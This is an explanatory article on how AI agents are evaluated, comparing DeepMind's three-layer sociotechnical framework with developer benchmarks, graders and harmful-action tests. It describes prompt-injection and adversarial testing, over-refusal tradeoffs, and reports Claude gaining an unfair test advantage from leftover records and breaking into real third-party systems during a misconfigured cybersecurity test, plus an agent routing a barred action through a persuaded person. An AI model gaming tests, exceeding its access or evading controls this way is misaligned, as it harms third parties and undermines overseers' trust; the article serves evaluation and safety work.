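# Testing AI agents by task success and by their effects on people and society

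## What does it mean to evaluate an AI agent, and where do the two approaches differ?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited supervision. Its tools may include a web browser, a command line, an email account or a company's booking system, and its goal might be to fix a bug or rebook a flight. Evaluating an agent means measuring how well it performs or what effects it has, and judging the result. Developers mostly do this by giving the agent set tasks in a test environment. They count how often it completes them (the task success rate) and how often it does something the testers have defined as harmful (the harmful-action rate). In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a wider evaluation that also covers effects on the people who use an AI system and on the institutions and economies around it.

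### How testing an agent differs from testing a chatbot

There is no sharp line between agents and other AI systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It rises with the difficulty and range of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of the environments it can work in, its ability to cope with the unexpected, and how much it does without human intervention. More than 40 experts met at the Brookings Institution in October 2025 to look for a shared definition but did not find one. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that some definitions are based on tool use, others are based on perceiving, planning and acting, and a few require that the system keep learning. They advise thinking of a spectrum and focusing on what a given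 system can do and what follows from deploying it.

A tester can evaluate a chatbot by asking a multiple-choice question and comparing the reply with an answer key. An agent also takes actions, such as editing a file or cancelling a booking, so the tester has to build an environment with tools for the agent to use and then work out how to grade what it did. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, trace most problems with agent tests to those two tasks.

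The changes can also be hard to undo. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If a chatbot had only suggested the trip, the user would have ignored it.

The number of steps also matters. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent, and any one error ruins the task, the agent completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. (This is pessimistic, since an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and go back.) One response is to test subtasks separately. Shavit and colleagues describe a company that built a cloud-computing troubleshooter on GPT-4 and wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. But an agent that does well on each subtask may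 still fail to chain them together reliably, and Shavit and colleagues see few better options than running the whole agent from start to finish, in conditions as close as possible to real use.

Finally, an agent can affect people who never took part in the user's conversation with it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, compare two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by looking for shared values and the other by making threats. They argue that current agent tests, which mainly measure outcomes, would miss this kind of difference. The difference affects the other party in the negotiation, who is neither the agent's user nor its developer.

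### The four steps, and where values come in

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), which contains the DeepMind proposal, divides an evaluation into four steps. The evaluator chooses a target, operationalises it (turns it into something one can observe and count), measures it, and judges the result against some threshold.

For example, a tester whose target is unwanted purchases could measure the share of simulated shopping tasks in which the agent buys something the user did not ask for. If this happens in four of 1,000 tasks, someone must then decide whether that rate is low enough to let the agent use a credit card.

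Counting unwanted purchases is fairly mechanical, but the other steps require value judgements. By choosing to measure them, the tester has decided that they matter more than, say, rudeness to shop staff, which the test will miss. The tester must also decide whether a purchase counts as unwanted if the user would have approved it when asked, and whether an agent passes if it stops to ask permission for every small purchase. Any single metric has to trade false alarms against misses, and no fact about the agent determines how to weigh them. The threshold depends on the use, since a rate of four in a thousand might be acceptable for groceries and intolerable for plane tickets. Weidinger and colleagues make the same point about factual errors, which matter more in a news app than in a tool for creative writing. They want thresholds to come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups, democratic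 institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected.

These choices also tend to persist. Early tests of language models measured social bias through associations between gender and occupation. Later tests of image generators measured it in much the same way, and Weidinger and colleagues suspect that the earlier choice influenced the later one.

An example in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) shows how much depends on the second step. An evaluator worried about misinformation could count how often an assistant makes false statements, measure how likely users are to believe them, or track how misinformation spreads through a society as more people take up assistants. All three are reasonable measures of the same concern, but they could easily lead to different conclusions. An assistant that is seldom wrong might do more damage than one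 that is often wrong, because people have stopped checking it.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures and its results hold in other settings.

τ-bench had a failure of the first kind. It is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and in one part the agent handles customer service for an airline. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should recognise this and decline. The original scoring rule also gave credit for an empty response. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, while an agent built on the language model GPT-4o scored 35 percent. The score therefore could not cleanly measure whether an agent understands ticketing rules. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that other researchers found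 dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, and that a revised version, τ-Bench Verified, corrects them.

Zhu and colleagues give two conditions for avoiding this kind of failure. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability being tested, and the scoring rule should pass the agent if and only if it solved the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws under the first condition and seven under the second.

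Even a benchmark that met both could measure too little. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises the possibility that a test of "tool use" covers only what a computer can easily score, such as whether the agent's calls to other software go through. "Success" can also mean several things. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy in force, and whether it was right to commit to the action at all. For example, an agent could rebook a passenger correctly but break the airline's rules while doing so.

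Making benchmark results carry over to other settings is harder than repairing a scoring rule, which is ordinary engineering work that nobody objects to. Even a flawless airline benchmark would contain only the requests its designers thought of. Tabassi and colleagues argue that no benchmark can replace assessment in context, through controlled pilots, monitored trials with real users and continued observation after release. The two approaches to evaluation differ on what remains uncertain once the scoring rule works.

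### The DeepMind proposal and the idea behind it

Weidinger and colleagues published their proposal in October 2023. They call it sociotechnical because it considers a technology together with the people and institutions that determine its effects. It has three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its components alone, the human interaction layer covers what happens when real people use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, markets, society and the environment. They wrote it for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, and said only that the framework might suit other kinds of AI. In April 2024, Gabriel and colleagues, a group that included many of the same people, applied it to advanced AI assistants, which they define as agents with a natural-language interface that plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf.

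The thinking comes from system safety engineering, which American aerospace engineers began in the 1950s to cope with the complexity of military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its best-known theorist, MIT aeronautics professor Nancy Leveson, distinguishes reliability from safety in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), because people often confuse the two. Reliability is the probability that a component will behave as specified. An engineer can define and measure it for a single valve on a workbench, although Leveson concedes that heat or magnetic interference can affect it. Safety is a property of the whole plant, so on this view it is meaningless to call the valve "safe" without knowing what it connects to. Similarly, pilots can carry out a landing procedure with perfect reliability at an airport where that procedure is dangerous. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) applies the argument to hospitals,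 where a treatment may work dependably for years until something around it changes.

Applied to AI, this argument treats a task success rate as a measure of reliability. Some critics say the same of safety scores. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) classes benchmark results for "safety" or "alignment" as properties of a component, which testers can measure because they have left out its surroundings. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on Leveson to make a related criticism of the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the science.

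The principle that a component test cannot guarantee safety seems right, but it does not show how often such tests mislead in practice. That will differ from one harm to another, and only evidence about AI systems can settle it. Leveson's remedy also differs from DeepMind's. Leveson wants engineers to identify hazards and impose constraints that keep the system out of them, and to use measurement to help do this. Weidinger and colleagues accepted the diagnosis and proposed a programme of further measurement in response. They add that evaluation will always miss some harms and needs governance and monitoring alongside it.

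### Developer practice, and how the two fit together

The other approach grew out of the benchmarks that AI researchers have long used to compare models, as those models began to take actions as well as answer questions. It has no founding paper. Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks that had won awards at academic conferences or were used by leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tasks include writing code, finding information and operating websites. Tests for harmful actions developed alongside these benchmarks. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, lists research on agents' performance and cost separately from research on their potential harms. In the latter category, it cites 2024 work by Andriushchenko and colleagues and 2025 work by the US AI Safety Institute. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a company that cannot test everything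 start with high-risk actions such as financial transactions.

All of this falls within the capability layer, the first layer of the DeepMind proposal. Weidinger and colleagues define that layer broadly enough to include a system's behaviour in new tasks and environments, as well as adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to provoke failures. An agent that serves a simulated customer of a simulated airline is still undergoing a capability test, because no real person is using it. They say evaluation at the human interaction layer always requires human participants, and in 2023 they considered simulated participants too immature to rely on. Comparing developer practice with the DeepMind proposal therefore means comparing one part of evaluation with what is claimed to be the whole. Weidinger and colleagues still consider that part necessary, calling capability evaluation "critical,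 but insufficient".

The dispute is about which decisions, if any, can be based on capability tests alone. A developer choosing between two versions of a model in the middle of training needs a quick, repeatable score, because a six-month study of users would finish long after the choice was made. Such a score may not be enough to decide whether to release an agent to the public or whether a hospital should adopt it. Gabriel and colleagues recognise both uses when they name two aims of evaluation, guiding development and informing responsible decisions.

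Whether a test needs users also depends on the harm. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, that is bad whoever the user is, and a well-built test environment can catch it. But an evaluator can only observe over-reliance, such as a user no longer checking the agent's work, if the test includes a user.

Agent benchmarks include far more context than a bench test of a single part, such as a valve. They give the agent tools, company rules and a customer who wants something, which narrows the gap between the two approaches. But designers fix that context in advance, and people often use AI systems in ways that nobody designed for. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI recognized this difficulty early. Their list of open questions includes how a company can evaluate the agent and its user in combination, and find the failures that appear only when the two interact.

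## How does Google DeepMind's three-layer proposal work?

The three layers (capability, human interaction and systemic impact) differ in how much of a system's surroundings the evaluator studies, from the system alone to a whole society. One harm can show up at all three. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary for a general audience, shows the layers as concentric rings, with an arrow labelled "context" pointing outwards.

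### The capability layer

Weidinger and colleagues' capability layer includes tests of a system's behaviour and of its parts, such as the training data or the filters that block harmful output. A part can itself cause harm. For example, a filter for toxic language may remove far more text from some social groups than from others. The layer also includes measuring the energy a model uses to answer a query, as an early sign of its environmental impact.

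One method is human annotation, in which people judge a sample of outputs against criteria such as whether they are offensive or misleading. Researchers often treat these judgements as the correct answers and calibrate automated scoring against them. But annotators seldom represent the public, and crowd workers have a financial reason to hurry, with some handing the work to an AI system. Researchers also tend to merge several people's ratings into one label, which hides disagreement. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples. Mistakes accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

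Benchmarks are cheaper and easy to repeat, but Weidinger and colleagues concede that they often support narrower conclusions than their names suggest. One test of harmful stereotypes, for example, included the association between "Norwegian" and "salmon". A model can also do well on one benchmark and badly on another that supposedly measures the same thing, and its training data may have included the answers.

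Adversarial testing, often called red teaming, is a good way to find out how hard it is to get harmful material out of a system, but its results depend on the testers' imagination and skill. People typically discover new failures after the public gets access.

### The human interaction layer

At this layer, the evaluator watches people use the system to see whether it does its job for them in practice, whether it works worse for some groups, and whether using it changes them. The evaluator can also treat the person and the system as a pair, for instance by comparing the code a programmer writes with an AI system to the code two programmers write together.

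Behavioural experiments bring participants into a controlled setting and vary one thing at a time, such as how human the system sounds. They are the best way to learn what causes what. However, the situation is artificial, the participants are mostly educated people from rich countries, and there are often too few of them to detect a small effect.

User research studies a particular product. Researchers might show two groups different versions of it, interview users, or ask them to think aloud as they work. The results often don't carry over to other products. Weidinger and colleagues add that companies have mostly used user research to improve their products, and have rarely published the results when they used it to assess risks.

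Passive monitoring, the study of records from a deployed system, avoids the artificial setting. Researchers used data from a platform where people practised the board game Go with an AI teacher, and found changes in their skill and playing style that lasted after the sessions ended. But monitoring rarely isolates causes. If the heaviest users of a companion chatbot are lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out.

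Some effects take months to appear, so researchers using any of these methods may have to follow the same people over time. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that short studies can miss lasting cognitive, developmental and emotional changes. They propose research that combines social science measures with computational methods, so that developers can notice such changes as they happen. Their proposal shows that the problem was still open three years after the framework appeared.

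### The systemic impact layer

A study of systemic impact can cover a whole economy or a single hospital. Some effects exist only in aggregate. For example, a writer who accepts a model's suggestions may lose very little, but if most writers accept the same suggestions, their writing becomes more alike.

In a staged release or pilot study, one business or hospital adopts the system while researchers observe. They may compare that organisation with others that did not adopt the system, or do ethnographic research inside it. Ethnographic research in one police force showed that an earlier kind of AI system had amplified unfair discrimination there. But a pilot already exposes real people to the system, and its findings may not apply elsewhere. It can also mislead because of what economists call equilibrium effects. For example, a tool that writes job applications might get its first hundred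 users more interviews but help nobody once every applicant has it.

Impact assessments draw on economic statistics, incident reports or interviews with the people affected. Some take place before release and rely on a list of guiding questions. Those done after release can detect changes, but it is hard to establish from them that the AI system was the cause, and they come too late to prevent the harm they record.

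Forecasts and simulations can come earlier. Economists have estimated which jobs AI might affect by comparing what AI systems can do with the tasks various jobs involve. These estimates depend heavily on how the economists define a capability, and they don't show whether an affected worker becomes more productive or loses their job.

### How the layers relate

Weidinger and colleagues say the three layers (the model, its users and society) have no order in time or importance, and an evaluator need not finish one before starting another. Before a model exists, one team can inspect the training data, another can study what makes people trust machines, and a third can look at how a comparable technology affected employment. They concede that the layers roughly follow the stages of a product's development.

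Xu and colleagues nonetheless treat the layers as a sequence. They map them onto the history of language technology, with capability tests before the 1990s, attention to human interaction after that, and systemic impact since ChatGPT. This may be a fair history of what researchers cared about, but it is a poor guide to planning an evaluation because it would put the study of society last.

The boundaries between layers are gradual, and one exercise can provide evidence about more than one. When a red-teamer attacks a model, whether the attack works is evidence about capability, and the effort it took is evidence about human interaction because it indicates how easily a malicious user could do the same. Outer layers also affect inner ones, since society shapes the annotators whose ratings shape the model.

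The framework gives less guidance on combining results. Weidinger and colleagues say that integrating all three layers gives a comprehensive evaluation, but they give no rule for doing so, and they warn that collapsing several tests into one score can hide individual failures. If a model does well on a benchmark but badly in a user study, an evaluator who follows the framework will know that both results matter but will still have to decide which should take priority.

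### The misinformation case

The paper's worked example is misinformation. Nobody can measure it directly, so Weidinger and colleagues break it into narrower concepts and look for a metric for each.

The main concept at the capability layer is factuality. A tester can check a model's statements against Wikipedia, count how many of them a reliable source supports, or ask questions that tempt the model to repeat popular falsehoods. All of these methods are harder to apply when the truth is disputed or changing, as it was early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A false output may also be harmless, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, which hardly anyone will believe. So the paper adds credibility, meaning how real an output seems, and social relevance. For example, a fake video of police violence matters more just before an election. Automated scores can measure how closely a generated image resembles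 real ones, but critics have found that some match human perception poorly.

At the human interaction layer, evaluators test whether people are actually deceived or persuaded. They can ask participants to tell real content from synthetic content, or record their political views before and after they read it. Several studies cited in the paper found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. People can also disbelieve something true. When some items carry a "fake" label, people may think the unlabelled ones are more accurate than they otherwise would, an effect that checking whether the labels are correct would not reveal.

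At the systemic impact layer, the evaluator looks at public trust in the media and how much synthetic content circulates. One model is an earlier study of fake news that used nationally representative samples of what Americans consumed on phones, computers and television. Another study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to an AI system. The paper also lists tests of watermarks, the hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, at this layer. That seems an odd choice, since whether a detector can find a watermark is a technical question, and it shows that the boundaries between the layers are loose.

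In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported it as real, and the US stock market briefly dipped. A factuality test would count this as one false image. Researchers would have to study the people who saw it to learn how many believed it, and its effects on news coverage and share prices depended on how newsrooms and markets work.

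The case is a good argument that each layer has something to measure. It is a weaker argument that the layers work together, because it draws on separate studies of different systems and doesn't follow any one system across all three layers.

### An illustration: a shopping agent that buys the wrong item

The same steps work for an agent, at least on paper. The following example and all its figures are invented.

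An evaluator tests two agents that buy household goods, counting a purchase as wrong if the item fails to match something the user specified, such as the size or model number. In thousands of simulated orders, agent A buys the wrong item 4 percent of the time and agent B 2 percent, so agent B looks twice as good. An adversarial tester might also hide instructions in a product listing to see whether either agent obeys them.

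Next, the evaluator recruits people to shop with the agents. At an error rate of 2 percent, someone who places 20 orders will see 0.4 errors on average, so the evaluator plants some. Agent A shows a photograph and asks for confirmation, and its users catch 75 percent of the mistakes before the order goes through. Agent B simply reports that it has finished, and its users catch 25 percent. The share of orders that end in a wrong delivery is then:

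- agent A: 4% × (1 − 0.75) = 1%
- agent B: 2% × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5%

The ranking has reversed, with agent A's users receiving 10,000 wrong items per million orders and agent B's receiving 15,000. The experiment is flawed, though, because frequent planted errors may make participants more watchful than they would be at home, so the real catch rates could be lower for both agents. A follow-up after several weeks of ordinary use would help show whether people had stopped checking.

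Neither study covers the sellers. If the agents' mistakes tend to favour shops that write their listings for machines, other shops may lose business or start to write the same way. An evaluator could release the agent in one city and compare sales and return rates there with those in a similar city. But sellers may not adapt until agents do a large share of shopping, so this pilot could easily show no effect.

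Someone then has to judge the results. A wrong-delivery rate of 1 percent may be acceptable to a buyer who gets free returns but a serious cost to the small seller who pays for them.

### Applying the layers to assistants

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* came out six months after the framework. Its chapter on evaluation, with Weidinger as first author, sorts the book's ethical concerns by layer. According to the chapter, most existing tests examine the model and use the results as a proxy for these concerns. For instance, testers check whether a model repeats private information from its training data, as a proxy for privacy leaks. They also check whether it claims to have a family history, because users may then come to think of it as a person.

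According to the chapter, adequate tests for manipulation and for inappropriate relationships between users and assistants are limited or missing, partly because these ideas are hard to turn into something observable. User well-being has the same problem. An evaluator could ask people how happy they feel after a session, but would learn little from their answers about a dependence that builds up over months.

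Manipulation has since received more attention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. It separates propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, or how far participants change their beliefs and behaviour. This closely follows the framework's logic, since propensity describes the model and efficacy describes its effect on people. Google DeepMind (2026) notes that the study covers general manipulation and does not test safeguards on dangerous topics such as terrorism.

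Even where methods for studying users exist, the chapter says that developers seldom apply them routinely to assistants, partly because such studies require time, participants, skill in designing experiments, a working interface and an internal ethics review. It proposes giving the job to user-testing teams. Most companies that make consumer products already have such a team, with much of the necessary skill and equipment.

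This advice is sensible and probably the quickest way to get more evidence, but it has a drawback that the chapter does not discuss. User-testing teams normally help make a product more appealing, and an assistant that people rely on too much can look like a success if appeal is the measure. The 2023 paper notes that user tests often don't receive the ethics scrutiny that psychology experiments do, and that some have harmed participants' well-being. A company that follows the chapter's advice would therefore need to change what the team reports and who reviews its studies, as well as giving it more to do.

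Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose assistant, so the chapter suggests that evaluators write out hypothetical uses step by step, beginning with risky ones such as medical or legal advice. It also suggests including uses that the designers never intended, such as a person growing emotionally attached to an assistant meant for office work.

### How well do the layers fit agents?

The original framework was for systems that generate content, which do much of their harm by influencing the people who read or view it. An agent can also do damage directly, as when it sends money to the wrong account, and testers can detect such errors in a test environment without any users. We can therefore learn more about some of an agent's harms from capability tests than the 2023 argument would imply.

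The human interaction layer has the opposite problem, because an agent may run with nobody watching. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) extended the three layers to workplace agents and compared agents that assist workers with agents that replace them. They had a language model generate 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks. When an agent assisted a worker, the typical risks fell on the worker, and these cases made up 97 percent of the scenarios about eroding skills or oversight. When the agent replaced the worker, the risks shifted to the organisation, and these cases made up 91 percent of the scenarios about financial loss. Workers rated a sample of the scenarios as plausible, at about 4 out of 5, but the scenarios are a model's guesses about what could go wrong and don't measure how often it does.

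Effects between agents are harder to place. La Malfa and colleagues put them in the capability layer, along with the agents' goals and environment, and give the example of two agents that take conflicting actions because nobody gave them rules for coordinating. But they classify the effect as systemic when trading agents amplify one another's errors until they disrupt a market. This is consistent with the original principle of sorting by what the evaluator studies. If two pricing agents keep prices high in a simulated market, the finding is about capability, while a finding about the prices real shoppers pay is systemic.

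But the 2023 proposal makes developers mainly responsible for the capability layer, and two agents that meet in a real market may come from different developers. Neither company can fully test the pair by testing its own product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) described the evidence on collusion and correlated failures among agents as limited. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) proposes simulating negotiations, approvals and other settings with several parties, and places these simulations in a separate layer for "social and ethical alignment". Under DeepMind's definitions they would be capability tests, so two evaluations that each have three layers can test quite different things.

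Harm to people who neither use a system nor see its output is the hardest to assign to a layer. The 2023 paper's human interaction layer includes anyone exposed to a system's output, even annotators paid to read toxic text. The 2024 chapter describes that layer more narrowly, as harm to a person interacting with the system. Neither version clearly covers a tenant whose application an agent discards unread. This is a systemic impact if it happens to thousands of tenants, but a single case doesn't clearly fit any layer.

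La Malfa and colleagues extend the human interaction layer to some people who work alongside an agent without necessarily using it. Their examples include a worker whose manager sets targets generated by an AI system, and one who works in a warehouse laid out for robots. The 2024 book goes further in principle, since it calls an assistant misaligned if it unduly favours its user at society's expense.

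The framework can still cover people other than the user. A capability test can count damage to a simulated bystander as a harmful action, and a study of negotiating agents can recruit people to act as the other party. But the evaluator has to remember to include these people, because a test built around an agent and its user will leave them out.

### The authors' own limits, and their later work

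Weidinger and colleagues discuss the limits of evaluation at length. Some gaps are unavoidable because evaluators can't test for failures that nobody has imagined. Others arise when effects are small and their causes are poorly understood. For example, people suspected a link between social media and teenage eating disorders long before there was good evidence for it.

In some cases measurement would itself do harm. To check whether a system works equally well for everyone, an evaluator may need to record people's ethnicity or sexual orientation, which could put them at risk. Recording these traits also means sorting people into fixed categories that may not fit them. Some communities may see a study as surveillance, or may not want to spend their time on it. These problems are in tension with the paper's main demand for more evaluation with more context, and the paper gives no general rule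 for when to stop.

They also hold that evaluation is never value-neutral, because evaluators choose the target, the metric, the threshold and whose views a test includes. English speakers and Western countries are over-represented, and a community missing from the tests is likely to be missing from the decisions that follow. They recommend that evaluators document these choices so that others can contest them.

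Weidinger and Isaac returned to the subject with co-authors from universities and other AI companies in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). They repeat the misinformation example in a shorter form and again say that evaluations are not neutral. Their main addition is a feedback loop between tests before release and evidence after it. Suppose a model writes code that passes every benchmark, but monitoring shows that users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. Developers could then add a test of how readable the code is. This partly answers how the layers should inform one another, since evidence about users gives developers a reason to change the capability test.

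The proposal's precedents come from medicine and transport. Reports of side effects after the release of Covid-19 vaccines revealed cases of heart inflammation, and led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosing for boys aged 12 to 17. Car safety shows that the target can change. The industry at first blamed drivers for accidents and responded with driving lessons and laws against drunk driving. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to seat belts and car design, under the name "crashworthiness". European rules later extended the idea to pedestrians and cyclists.

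## How do developers test agents for task success and harmful actions?

Developers can measure both task success and harm in the same test environment. In a simulated shop, for example, a tester can check whether an agent refunds a customer who is owed money, then change the customer's story so that no refund is due and check whether the agent gives one anyway.

### One test from start to finish

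*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, outlines a test in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The version below adds a few invented details.

The tester starts by building the environment, here a small imitation of a shop's computer system. Its database holds one customer, an order for an $80 kettle and a complaint that the kettle arrived broken. The agent gets tools for looking up the refund policy, verifying a customer's identity, issuing a refund and sending a confirmation. A language model cannot operate these tools by itself, so a program called a harness or scaffold carries out its requests and returns the results. The test therefore measures the model and the harness together, and a better harness can raise the same model's score.

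The task consists of a starting situation and a definition of success. A second language model plays the customer, though it may not behave like a real one. It follows a brief in which the customer has her order number, is annoyed and wants a refund. As the agent and the simulated customer talk, software records every message, tool call and result in a transcript.

The tester then examines the final state of the environment, which Anthropic calls the outcome. The tester checks whether the database contains a refund, even if the agent told the customer that her refund was on its way.

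Graders score the agent's performance. In Anthropic's outline, one grader checks the database for a resolved ticket and a completed refund. Another searches the transcript for required steps, such as an identity check and a refund of no more than $100. A third sets a limit of ten turns. The fourth, a language model, reads the transcript and judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. The tester can require a pass from every grader or combine their scores. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that verifies the customer and identifies the problem but never issues the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

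The tester has to restore the environment to its original state before the next run. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left over from earlier runs.

Developers also have to seal the environment off from the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

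### What the grader should check

A grader written as ordinary code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A language model handles open-ended work better, but its grades vary, and developers have to calibrate them against human judgement. Human experts' grades are the standard for judging the other two methods, but experts are slow and expensive. Anthropic advises using code where possible, a model where necessary and people sparingly.

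Developers also have to choose between grading the result and grading the steps that led to it. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, recommends checks on intermediate steps. In its example, a user asks about the weather in Mountain View, and the agent passes only if it searched the web. A check on the answer alone would also pass an agent that guessed correctly from memory. Anthropic warns against demanding a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers didn't anticipate.

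These two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Google's example requires only one tool call, which can happen at any point, and Anthropic's own refund outline requires an identity check. It makes sense to let the agent choose its steps unless a particular step matters in itself. Steps often matter in tests for harm. For example, if an agent posts a customer's address on a public website and then deletes the post, a test that checks only the final state would miss the disclosure.

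Grading errors can change scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95 percent. METR, an independent evaluator, found tasks in its own benchmark whose instructions were to reach a stated score but whose graders required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

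It is sometimes unclear whether the grader is at fault. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic thinks the agent found a better solution for the user. The airline might disagree, and better grading code wouldn't settle whose interests should define success.

The main remedy in Anthropic's guide is to read transcripts. The guide also recommends writing a reference solution for each task, to prove that the task is solvable, and asking whether two experts would independently give the same verdict. If a leading model fails a task in 100 out of 100 runs, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

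The choice of tasks can also skew an agent's behavior, even when every grader works. When Anthropic's engineers built tests for web search, they included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that did not, such as who founded Apple. If they had tested only the first kind, they might have built an agent that searched for almost everything.

### Success once, and success every time

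An agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, so testers often run each task several times. They can then report either the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, written pass@k, or the probability that all k succeed, written pass^k. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

| Success rate per run | At least one success in eight runs | Success in all eight runs |
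|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |

An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of runs has about a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, but it is practically certain to succeed at least once in eight runs. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success, suits a programmer who can test eight proposed fixes and keep one that works, while pass^k, the chance of succeeding every time, suits a shop whose agent will meet the same request from eight customers.

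The 43 percent figure applies to an agent with a 90 percent chance of success on every task. Another agent might always succeed at nine tasks in ten and always fail at the tenth. Its average would also be 90 percent, but it would pass all eight runs on 90 percent of the tasks. This second agent would be much easier to work with, because its user could learn which tasks not to give it. A tester who ran each task only once could not tell the two agents apart.

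The measured success rate is uncertain, especially when the test is small. If an agent passes 45 of 50 tasks, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is roughly plus or minus eight percentage points. With 1,000 tasks and the same pass rate, it would be about two. Anthropic nevertheless suggests starting with only 20 to 50 tasks, taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough for a small test to detect. A mature agent may need a larger and harder test, since a small one could not reliably detect a two-point improvement.

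Developers want an agent to score low at first on a test of new abilities, so that there is room to improve. Once the agent passes nearly everything, the test is saturated and can no longer measure progress. Developers can still use it as a regression test, rerunning it after each change to check that nothing has broken.

### Measuring harmful actions

The most direct safety measure is the share of malicious tasks that an agent refuses. The tester asks for help with something harmful, such as fraud, and supplies tools that would make it possible. Testers can grade a chatbot on its reply, but an agent might do part of the task and then say it can't help. For this reason, the agent tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, grade the agent's actions as well as its final response.

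An agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so testers also count refusals of legitimate tasks. Malicious and legitimate requests can be hard to tell apart in security work, where a request to look for weaknesses in a network may come from its owner or from a thief. Suppose agent A refuses 95 percent of malicious tasks and 20 percent of legitimate ones, while agent B refuses 85 percent and 2 percent. Which agent is better depends on how much damage the malicious tasks could do and how much the legitimate work is worth.

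Other tests measure whether an agent resists prompt injection, in which a third party hides hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The tester plants such instructions in the environment, gives the agent an ordinary task and checks whether it carries them out. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it does. A good test also checks whether the agent finishes the user's task, because an agent could resist every email attack by ignoring all email, but it would then fail at tasks that require reading email.

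The result depends heavily on the attacker. A fixed list of old attacks gives repeatable scores, but a developer may have trained the model to resist those attacks. OpenAI also uses attackers that adjust their strategy in response to the model's answers. When testing whether attackers can talk the model into giving harmful help, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it stays safe across all n attempts. This applies pass^k to safety, which is appropriate because a real attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

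Agents can also do damage that nobody asked for. To measure this, the tester compares the environment before and after the run and looks for changes that the task did not authorise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the same release, lists unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls. It is hard to decide what the user has authorised. If a user asks an agent to free up space on a computer, the agent should delete temporary files but not family photographs. The request mentions neither, so the tester has to decide before the test which deletions are allowed.

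Changes in files and accounts may not reveal every harmful action. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent barred from some action could persuade a person by email to take it instead. Sending email is allowed, so a grader that checks only for forbidden tool calls would miss this.

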